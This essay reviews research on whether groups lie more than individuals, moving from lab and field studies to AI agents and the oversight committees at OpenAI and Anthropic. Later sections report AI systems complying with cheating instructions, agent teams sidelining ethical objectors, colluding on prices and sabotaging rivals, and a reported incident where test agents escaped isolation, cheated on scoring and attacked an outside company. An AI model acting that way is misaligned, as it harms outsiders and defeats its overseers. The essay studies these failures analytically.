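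The consequences of a disagreement may matter as much as the number of votes required. In the Munich groups with common pay, a member who refused to go along with a lie cost everyone in the group money. Schikora's rule was better designed because a disagreement stopped the corrupt deal, but officials could talk each other out of a refusal. Making the first refusal final might have kept corruption close to the level of a lone official, although people might vote differently if they knew they could not reconsider. It would also lose some of the benefit of discussion.

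Secret ballots have a similar drawback because they give cover to members who want to do harm, as happened among the Slovak students who could destroy other people's money. Some people seek such cover, as in an experiment by Björn Bartling and others, cited by Jiang and Villeval, in which people voted strategically to avoid casting the deciding vote for an unpopular result. A unanimity rule makes that harder. But secret ballots also protect members from pressure to agree with the majority, and that pressure changed many people's choices in the Amsterdam experiment on risk. One compromise would be to collect votes privately before any discussion and show them later to an auditor, but these experiments did not test this.

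### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks these rules by how directly and how often experiments have tested their effect on group dishonesty, starting with the best-supported finding.

| Rule | Apparent effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Require a second approver | No reliable protection, and two officials may be more corrupt than one | Two experiments on officials agree, while two on bribers conflict |
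| Show reports to outsiders | Usually less lying | Several experiments, but mostly on people acting alone |
| Choose members who follow rules | Less lying when members cannot talk | Two experiments by one team, with conflicting evidence from groups that talk |
| Show reports to colleagues | More lying among teenagers, and easier coordination among dishonest students | Two experiments by one team on teenagers, and one on students |
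| Punish the whole group | Less cheating, but far from none | One experiment compares it with individual punishment |
| Rotate members | Less coordinated lying, with no clear saving of money | One experiment on lying and one on bribery |
| Change the voting rule | Unknown for honesty | Jury and stag hunt experiments that did not measure lying |

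## Do laboratory results hold for real committees?

Most participants in experiments on group decisions were students who could earn a few euros and then go home. In the lying experiments that Leib and colleagues combined, participants whose ages were recorded averaged about 26, and a group's highest and lowest possible earnings differed by about $16 on average. The managers who oversee a payment agent may have known each other for years, may expect bonuses of thousands of euros, and may lose their jobs if they approve a fraud.

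### What do the experiments leave out?

Leib and colleagues included only experiments in which nobody punished lying, so their averages probably make groups look more dishonest than they would be at work, where lying can be punished. Career concerns should usually discourage fraud too, but they can encourage it if the person who suggests a false figure also decides who gets promoted.

Strangers of equal rank who chat for a few minutes don't face the pressures of a close-knit group with a directive leader. According to Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, such groups avoid conflict by criticising ideas less, and so make worse decisions. Kugler and colleagues report little support for the theory as a whole, although some studies confirm that directive leaders limit discussion. *Moderation in Groups* (Adams and Ferreira, 2010) describes earlier research in which share returns varied more at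 firms with powerful chief executives. A dominant member may therefore undo a committee's tendency to avoid extremes, though unstable firms may also be more inclined to give one person power.

Friends may find it easier than strangers to object, but they may also know who will go along with a lie. The Slovak experiments on destruction don't show whether familiarity helps or harms, because the groups of classmates were also younger than the university students. Older groups do seem to lie less. Leib and colleagues found that the standardised group report fell by half a percentage point for each extra year in the members' average age, though the trend was not significant among groups that agreed on one report.

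Expertise should reduce errors by individuals and groups alike, so groups have less room to outperform individuals. If each person has a 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one of three will solve it 87.5% of the time, a gain of 37.5 percentage points over a person working alone. If each person is an expert with a 90% chance, the gain is at most 9.9 percentage points.

Real committees also have more time. The Munich groups chatted for less than three minutes on average, while a board can ask for documents and return to a question next month. The extra time might help its members find mistakes or excuses, and there is little evidence on which is more likely.

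Higher stakes make lying more profitable but can also make it harder to excuse. In experiments where members reported one after another, the standardised group report was 1.3 points higher for every extra dollar a group could earn. That trend must level off because the scale stops at 100%, so it can't be extrapolated to a fraud worth thousands of dollars.

### Do groups lie as much outside the laboratory?

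Leib and colleagues found much less lying outside the laboratory. The average standardised group report was 46.52% in laboratories, 37.50% online and 12.69% in field studies. The laboratory and field experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much groups could earn, and adjusting for several of these differences reduced the gap between them from 34 to 27 points.

Most of these "field" studies were ordinary laboratory tasks run outside the laboratory. Researchers observed everyday behaviour in only two of the 16 conditions, both at the same restaurant. The gap between laboratory and field also came mainly from tasks in which members reported one after another. Among groups that agreed on a single report, as most committees do, Leib and colleagues found no significant difference, but the estimate was so imprecise that a large gap in either direction is possible.

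Who took part may explain the gap better than where the study was held. People sign up for laboratory and online studies, often for the money, while field researchers approach people who had not planned to take part. Suppose 30 out of every 100 residents of a town would lie for a few euros. If 30% of the liars sign up for a laboratory study, but only 10% of the honest residents do, the study would have nine liars and seven honest people, a lying rate of 56%. The rate among people approached in the street would be 30%.

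Leib and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it directly. Even if it is right, passers-by may be no better a guide to committees than student volunteers. Managers also choose to apply for their jobs, and companies choose whom to hire, so a committee could be more or less honest than the public.

*Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013) reports a rare test of groups who did not know they were in a study. Diners in Israel who paid in cash were deliberately given 10 or 40 shekels too much change, about $3 or $12. Diners at 128 of 192 tables kept the money. Tables of two were not significantly more likely to return it than people eating alone. With only about 95 tables of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, and at some tables the second diner may never have looked at the change.

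Women returned the money much more often than men, but a man and a woman dining together returned it about as often as men did. One diner's willingness to keep the money may have been enough for the pair to keep it. In the groups that met by video, by contrast, those with one woman lied much less often than all-male groups.

Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021), in *A field experiment on dishonesty*, repeated the study with 219 customers at two Czech restaurants. All of them paid individually, so the results bear on reputation but not on how groups behave. When the extra change was 100 crowns, about €4, every repeat customer returned it, compared with 71% of first-time customers. Repeat customers may have cared more about what the staff thought of them. But reputation made hardly any difference when the amount was only 20 crowns, which 63% of repeat customers and 61% of first-time customers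 returned.

### Cheating by professional investors

Evidence on professionals comes mostly from their trading records, because few experiments randomly assign practising directors or officials to decide alone or together. In *Portfolio Pumping and Managerial Structure*, Patel and Sarkissian (2021) studied an illegal way for fund managers to inflate their reported results. On the last trading day of the year, a manager buys large amounts of a share the fund already owns, which pushes up its price. If the share closes at $101 instead of $100, the fund values all its holdings of that share at $101, even if the price falls back the next day.

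Patel and Sarkissian compared the daily returns of 3,929 American share funds between 1992 and 2015. The unusual year-end rise in returns was 45% smaller for funds run by teams than for funds run by one person. It was 36% smaller with two managers, 46% smaller with three and 54% smaller with four or more. In the video experiment, by contrast, larger groups lied more often.

Fund companies did not assign managers to teams at random, and cautious companies may prefer teams, so Patel and Sarkissian also looked at funds that switched from one manager to a team. These funds had year-end and quarter-end returns 50% to 65% lower than similar funds that kept a single manager. Lasting differences between companies alone are therefore less likely to explain the result, though a company might introduce a team and stricter controls at the same time.

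Teams also had less to gain from cheating. Investors put a lot of new money into the funds with the best results, but less into those run by teams than into those run by lone managers. This cannot fully explain the difference, because teams also inflated their returns less among funds with average or poor results, where teams and lone managers had similar incentives. Patel and Sarkissian think that colleagues monitored each other and that sharing the rewards gave each of them less reason to cheat.

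Fund managers who notice a colleague cheating can report it, and fund companies can see what each manager trades. In the United States, people who plan a crime together can face a separate conspiracy charge. Members of the Munich groups also saw each other lie, but they had nobody to report it to and faced no punishment. If these differences explain the contrast, adding managers to a committee is more likely to reduce fraud when someone outside can trace each manager's decisions and punish misconduct.

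The trading records are indirect evidence, however. They show unusual price movements but cannot prove that a particular manager intended to inflate them.

### Do real groups make better investments?

Prather and Middleton (2002), in *Are N + 1 Heads Better Than One?*, compared fund teams with lone managers and found no difference in risk-adjusted returns. They considered this consistent with the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect publicly available information. If so, even a team that reasons better will struggle to beat the market. The result therefore does not contradict the laboratory evidence that groups do better when someone can prove an answer right.

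Later data suggest that teams may have a small advantage. In *To Group or Not to Group?* (2017), Patel and Sarkissian checked fund databases against official filings for 100 funds. Two databases often used in earlier studies correctly recorded whether a fund had one manager or several in only 77% and 83% of cases, compared with 96% for a newer database. Using the newer one, they estimated that teams added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to returns between 1992 and 2010, without taking more risk. On a $10,000 investment, that is $30 to $40 a year.

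Recording errors can hide such an advantage. Suppose teams really earn 0.4 points more, there are equal numbers of team and solo funds, and a database puts 20% of each in the wrong category. The apparent advantage then shrinks to 0.24 points. But random errors would not explain why two of the earlier studies found that teams did worse than lone managers. Prather and Middleton used data from 1981 to 1994, so the errors in the later databases don't explain their result either.

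Investment clubs provide a clearer example of a weakness that groups also show in the laboratory. These are small groups, often of friends, relatives or coworkers, who pool their money and typically meet for about two hours a month to discuss shares and vote on what to buy. *Good Reasons Sell*, by Barber, Heath and Odean, compared the purchases of 166 clubs with those of 66,465 individuals at an American brokerage. It used *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies to identify shares that would be easy to recommend to others. When clubs bought shares in ranked companies, 73% of their purchases were in the top 30% of the ranking, compared with 56% for individuals.

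These companies did not produce better returns, presumably because their good reputations had already raised their share prices. The club members knew each other, had their own money at stake and had far longer to talk than most laboratory groups, but they still favoured choices that were easy to defend. Club members are not a random sample of investors, but in a separate survey 62% of club members also invested on their own, so the difference probably isn't explained only by the kind of person who joins a club. Three managers choosing a supplier for their payment agent might similarly favour a well-known one without asking whether it is worth the price.

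The clubs' poor profits are weaker evidence of bad judgement. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Profits*, found that the average club earned 14.1% a year, compared with 16.4% for the average individual and 17.9% for a market index. About a third of the gap between clubs and individuals came from trading costs, because clubs made smaller trades, which cost proportionately more. The rest came from the types of shares they preferred, which happened to do badly in those years.

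### Are real groups less extreme?

Every year, people bet on the minute when the ice on Alaska's Tanana River will break up. In 2002 a ticket cost $2 and the jackpot was $304,000. Adams and Ferreira used the names on 290,051 guesses to distinguish betting pools from individuals. The average guess was 4 May for both, but the pools' guesses varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.94 days compared with 6.84 for individuals. The pattern was the same in the 2008 data.

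The pools' guesses were more moderate than individuals' guesses, following the historical pattern of break-up dates more closely, but they were not clearly more accurate. In 2002, about 6% of both pools' and individuals' guesses named the correct day. Kugler and colleagues, however, describe the pools' guesses as closer to the actual break-up.

Pools may have made fewer extreme guesses because their members compromised, or because people with unusual hunches preferred to bet alone. Adams and Ferreira looked at people who bet both alone and in pools, and found that they were more likely to make their extreme guesses alone, so the difference can't arise only because moderate people join pools. But some people may have saved their odd guesses for their own tickets, perhaps after failing to persuade a pool, so compromise may not be the whole explanation either.

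### Which findings carry over best?

The tendency of groups to avoid extremes has the best support outside the laboratory. It appears in bets on when river ice will break up, as well as in experiments on gifts and lotteries. Patel and Sarkissian also found that team-run funds had smaller swings in the part of their returns that market-wide movements did not explain. Groups' preference for easily defended choices also carries over, though the evidence comes mainly from investment clubs. Their better reasoning may carry over to tasks with provable answers, such as finding a duplicate invoice, but picking shares is a poor test of this. These field studies provide no evidence on whether real committees treat outsiders worse than individuals do.

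Rates of lying carry over least from the laboratory to real committees. That 90% of student groups in Munich lied is no reason to expect 90% of management committees to falsify a report. A difference between two conditions can be more stable than the rates, as the restaurant experiments show. In Israel, a third of tables returned the extra change, while 70% of the Czech customers did. Yet giving people the larger sum raised their chance of returning it by similar amounts, 17.4 percentage points in Israel and 21.7 in the Czech Republic.

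Whether groups differ from individuals in the same way at work as in the laboratory depends on how groups reach their decisions. Suppose people deciding alone would lie 60% of the time in the laboratory but only 10% of the time at work. If one member who is willing to lie can always persuade the other two, groups of three would lie more often than individuals in both places, 94% of the time in the laboratory and 27% at work. If the majority prevails instead, groups would lie 65% of the time in the laboratory and 3% at work. They would then be slightly more dishonest than individuals in the laboratory but more honest at work, even though they decide by the same rule in both places.

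## What changes when the tool is an AI agent?

In an ordinary die-roll experiment, a person who wants to lie has to enter the false number themselves. A manager with a payment agent can give it a goal without saying how to reach it, and leave any lying to the agent. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes people more willing to cheat. Its American participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

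In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and each could instruct it in only one way. Some wrote a rule for every possible roll, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 2. Others chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, occasionally exaggerated, or all sixes. A third group set a goal on a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and they behaved much like the people in the first study.

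| How participants reported | Share who were honest (both studies, approximately) |
|---|---|
| Entered the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | 75% |
| Chose example reports | 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | 15% |

People became less honest as their instructions became vaguer. Köbis and colleagues think this is because someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to state the lie, much as people can avoid making a selfish choice themselves by hiring someone else to make it. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules had to state the lie outright and still cheated about five times as often as people who reported for themselves, a result the researchers had not expected.

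The 15% figure probably makes the dial look worse than it is. Participants counted as honest only if they chose the most accurate position, so someone who set the dial at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. The overall pattern is more reliable because it also appeared when the researchers measured how much people inflated their reports.

### Does the agent obey?

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the share was about the same for humans and machines. Three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and a fourth, Llama 3.3, carried out 79%. Köbis and colleagues also gave the instructions to 975 people, who had a financial incentive to follow them. Across this task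 and a later one about taxes, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating.

Of the 390 instructions for machines, 55 were to cheat fully, or about 14 in every 100. A machine that obeys 95% of the time would carry out 13 of those 14, while human agents who obey 40% of the time would carry out five or six. A human agent who might refuse acts as a second approver. The bribed officials in Munich did poorly in that role, but they could persuade each other and hoped for more bribes. These human agents received only a written instruction, and most did not carry it out.

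In the tax task, which was closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of equivalent requests in the die-roll task. They may have complied less often because the charity would lose money, which seemed to matter to the German groups. Köbis and colleagues suggest instead that the models were more cautious because tax evasion is a familiar offence.

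Warnings reduced obedience, and the most effective was a flat ban on misreporting added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked well on GPT-4 but much less well on the other three models, which mostly kept cheating in the die-roll task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. There is less reason to think the result about the dial is out of date, because it depends on people rather than on any particular model.

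Everyone in these studies gave instructions alone, and Köbis and colleagues list teams of people and machines as a subject for future research. Under the aggregation benchmark, if 25% of people cheat when they have to write rules, three people voting by majority would cheat 16% of the time. If 85% cheat when they only set a goal, the majority would cheat 94% of the time. Voting would therefore widen the gap between the two kinds of instruction, even if nobody changed their mind. Discussion could raise both figures, as it did in the Munich groups, but we can't tell from the benchmark whether it would.

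### When each person has an agent

In some organisations, several people with different interests each have their own agent. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 243 people in groups of three. The players held coloured chips worth different amounts to different players, so trading could leave everyone better off. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined.

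Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A Delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. The same language model powered all three, and players could choose to play without its help.

In an earlier experiment without AI, human groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade. Access to the Delegate was associated with an increase of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Zhu and colleagues describe the Delegate's effect as significant, but after their own correction for making three comparisons, the p-value is 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment rather than a randomly assigned control group.

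Players preferred to keep control. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the Advisor and 19% picked the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues argue that people wasted good advice by changing or ignoring it, often because they favoured cautious swaps that looked even. Time pressure may be part of the reason, because the model took about 10 of the 60 seconds allowed for each proposal, which left people less time to consider its advice. The Delegate did not need people to have time to consider advice.

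This is evidence that human checks can have a cost, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Nobody outside the game could lose money and no move broke a rule, so the players had no harmful moves to catch. A manager who overrides a payment agent may also sometimes block a good transaction, but that loss could be worth accepting if the same habit stops a fraud.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people into groups of four that faced a shared risk. Each person started with 40 coins and could pay up to 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least 80 coins, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose everything.

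Someone who pays 2 coins a round finishes with 20 if the others do the same. If nobody pays, each person has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. A group could therefore reasonably aim for the target or gamble, but paying in 70 coins and then missing the target was worse than either, because the group gave up those coins and still faced the gamble.

Some participants chose each payment themselves. Others programmed a simple agent beforehand to pay an amount that depended on what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round, and couldn't change its settings during a game. People who programmed agents paid something in more of the rounds, but their groups did not reach the target more often. When participants could pay any whole number of coins from 0 to 4, about half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups whose members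 chose each payment themselves. When they could pay only 0, 2 or 4 coins, the success rates did not differ significantly.

Groups with agents had trouble hitting the target precisely. They sometimes paid far too much and sometimes fell a little short, while people playing for themselves could see a shortfall coming and make it up. In a summary from the Brussels university VUB, Tom Lenaerts, who led the study, says that delegating works only if people "continue to think actively" about how they set up their agents. Encouragingly, after a failed game, people who used agents increased their payments, while groups without agents tended to pay less than groups that had succeeded.

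*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an earlier study from the same line of research, reported more favourable results for such agents. It used groups of six and a 90% risk of losing everything, so agents may help more when the group is larger or the danger is greater.

### Do teams of AI agents behave worse than single agents?

A company can also hand a job to a team of agents that divide the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

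The study used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical limits. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy advised a client, each case based on a real penalty imposed by an American federal agency. One client was a regional bank that wanted more profit, a goal the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory loans. The remaining two were programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating fewer people saved money but missed more cases.

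For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the programming jobs, the researchers measured the results directly, such as the share of false articles recommended. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1. The scores measure how far the work went in each direction, not how many teams crossed a line.

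| Difference between teams and single agents | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News articles | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but these refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had produced them also found the teams' work less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

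The gap nearly closed in two of the three settings with the newer Opus 4.5. The teams' business advantage almost disappeared too, which suggests that much of it had come from crossing ethical limits. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, though one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled to work in a team at all. Being in a team therefore doesn't always make agents behave worse, and a company can't assume that one model's result applies to the next.

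The researchers read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, often contributed without considering ethics. Agents that could see the whole task raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then removed the objectors from the mailing list. In one programming run, an agent that had built a balanced way of ranking articles approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

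This resembles human officials who oppose a corrupt deal and then give in, but the decision rules differed. Schikora's officials each had a veto, while agents in the consultancy that objected could not stop the others, so a proposal needed only enough willing agents to finish it. Under such a rule, a larger team can behave worse than a single agent even if no agent influences another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the general point that a group need not have the safety properties of its members.

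The team's structure mattered little. Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, and neither hierarchical nor flat teams closed the gap.

### Familiar weaknesses and new ones

Human groups often neglect facts that only one member knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar failure in groups of four AI agents. Each agent knew some facts the others did not, and the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A company that splits a supplier's records among four agents could therefore get a worse decision than if it gave them all to one.

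Agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders, such as customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Anthropic tested how AI agents behave when their instructions conflict. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others were there. Every model tested began to sabotage the competing work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models either ended by force or never settled. The same kind of conflict could arise if three department heads gave their agents conflicting orders about one set of accounts.

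### Hundreds of agents join an attack

The largest example comes from an accident in July 2026, when the AI company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, examine what had happened. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

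Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of flaws in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and then for ways to cheat together. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Participation had been about 20% until one agent showed that a break-in was possible. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's search for ways to cheat, and they generally tended to help what they called their "peers". Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

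The agents' behavior clearly resembles that of human groups. In the German donation experiment, people were far more likely to keep the money once someone else had destroyed the donation. People also seem to lie more when they discover that others are willing to lie. But most people who lied together stood to share the proceeds, while the agents had separate tasks and scores, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which one researcher thought could explain their behavior.

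The 700 does not measure the rate of misbehaviour in groups. Nobody gave the same agents the same chance to attack alone, so their behaviour in a group can't be compared with their behaviour alone. Most of the agents that found the message board had already been looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of those involved also ran on a single internal OpenAI model, so their decisions were more like one decision repeated many times than like the votes of 700 people.

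Another weakness of the evidence is that Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the material, because there was far too much for three people to read. They noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

### Do language models shift when they talk?

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), the most direct test among language models, found no sign of the group polarisation seen in people. Across 24 set-ups, groups of agents moved by an average of −0.09 points on the rating scale. The standard deviation was 0.56 points, so groups in some set-ups moved noticeably, but not in a consistent direction. Getting the agents to express their values increased discussion but not polarisation.

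One reason may be that the agents rarely change their minds. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) had agents replay a human experiment in which advisers chose between a safe policy and a risky one. The agents acknowledged each other's arguments but seldom gave up their first position, so the outcome depended largely on the group's structure and its rule for combining opinions. If this is typical, the aggregation benchmark should predict the choices of a committee of agents better than those of a committee of people.

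*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) also found no shift to an extreme. Pairs of agents chose a location in a foraging game, where going further forward brought more reward and more danger. When the two agents had different attitudes to risk, the pair ended up between the positions each had chosen alone. Since the study recorded the midpoint of each pair, this may be little more than averaging.

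Other experiments find that groups of models differ from single ones. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), pairs and trios that discussed moral dilemmas became more willing to accept harm to one person for the greater good. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes groups that developed a bias even though their members had none alone. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), differences in risk-taking between models became more extreme when they played together. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which agents converged in debates but polarised in some social networks.

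These experiments use different models, tasks and prompts, and there are too few of them to tell which difference matters. A company that wants to know whether its own team of agents takes more risks after discussion would have to test that team.

### Copies of one model

A group of agents may behave like a group of people for a different reason. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) shows this with the shared-danger game from Brussels. If every player is a copy of a model that always pays its fair share, the group will reach the target exactly and look as if it had weighed the risk. Removing the risk tests whether it had, because paying in is then a waste, and some models still paid. Telling the models to care only about their own payoff stopped most of these payments, but under that instruction only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid little when the risk was low and its fair share when the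 risk was high.

Copies also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which left them all worse off. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and run on different models, but still much less than among people.

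Adding people to the group does not necessarily restore the variety. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents worked toward a shared way of describing things. The people adjusted more than the agents, so when agents made up a third of the group, the consensus moved toward them. Agents running on a weaker model had much less influence.

Shared errors matter most when a company uses several agents to check one another. Suppose three copies of an agent each fail to notice a false invoice 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss it about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Adding more copies would hardly lower that figure.

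## What do the findings predict for committees that control AI agents?

Copies of an agent that share a blind spot can't reliably check one another, so AI companies also need people to decide what their agents may do. At the largest companies, executives make the most serious of these decisions, such as whether to release a new model, and boards and committees oversee them. The experiments suggest asking of any such arrangement who decides and by what rule, whether the members profit together, who would bear the harm, whether one member can start or stop an action, and whether it is safe to object.

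### OpenAI's board and safety committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models. It appoints and removes the company's directors and owns 26% of its shares (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety questions, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making highly capable AI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

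A staff panel first assesses a model's risks. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. One person can therefore start a release, although the committee can stop it. The memorandum sets no voting rule for the committee, so it is unclear whether a single worried member could stop a release.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. The committee's requests for more information had also held up other models.

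How well a veto works depends on what the committee knows. Suppose a chief executive would approve half of all dangerous models, and the committee would stop 60% of those if it knew of the danger. Then 20% of dangerous models would get through. If the committee heard of the danger only half the time, it would stop 30% of the dangerous models the chief executive approved, and 35% of all dangerous models would get through.

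OpenAI's agents gave early signs of trouble before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. They would depend on OpenAI's preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

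Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people must put the mission first in one role and weigh profits in the other. That makes the directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board important. Kolter is not allowed to join the company's board, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a requirement for a second such director within a year. Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appears to fill that place. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the safety committee, and he has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company.

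Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI deserves credit for putting someone with this view on the committee, but Not For Private Gain points out that two other new directors run companies that are OpenAI customers.

Those who would be harmed are not on the committee. They include users of OpenAI's products, firms such as Hugging Face and, in the worst case, everyone.

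OpenAI's history also gives reason to doubt whether a formal power will hold under pressure. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. Still, unlike an adviser, the present committee can refuse without first persuading the chief executive.

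### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave the new shareholders little control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and a majority later.

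Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. By contrast, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. The case for the arrangement is that the trustees, who do not gain when the share price rises, choose most of the board.

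The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. This protects them from shareholders, but a trustee who keeps disagreeing with the rest may not get another term. The four in office are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

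The trustees can replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop a dangerous agent. It is also unclear who would make that decision day to day. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

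The trust can lose its majority on Anthropic's board when one of its seats is empty. Shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that one of the trust's four seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break ties. The six sitting directors could then split three against three, leaving the decision to the chief executive, who is one of the founders.

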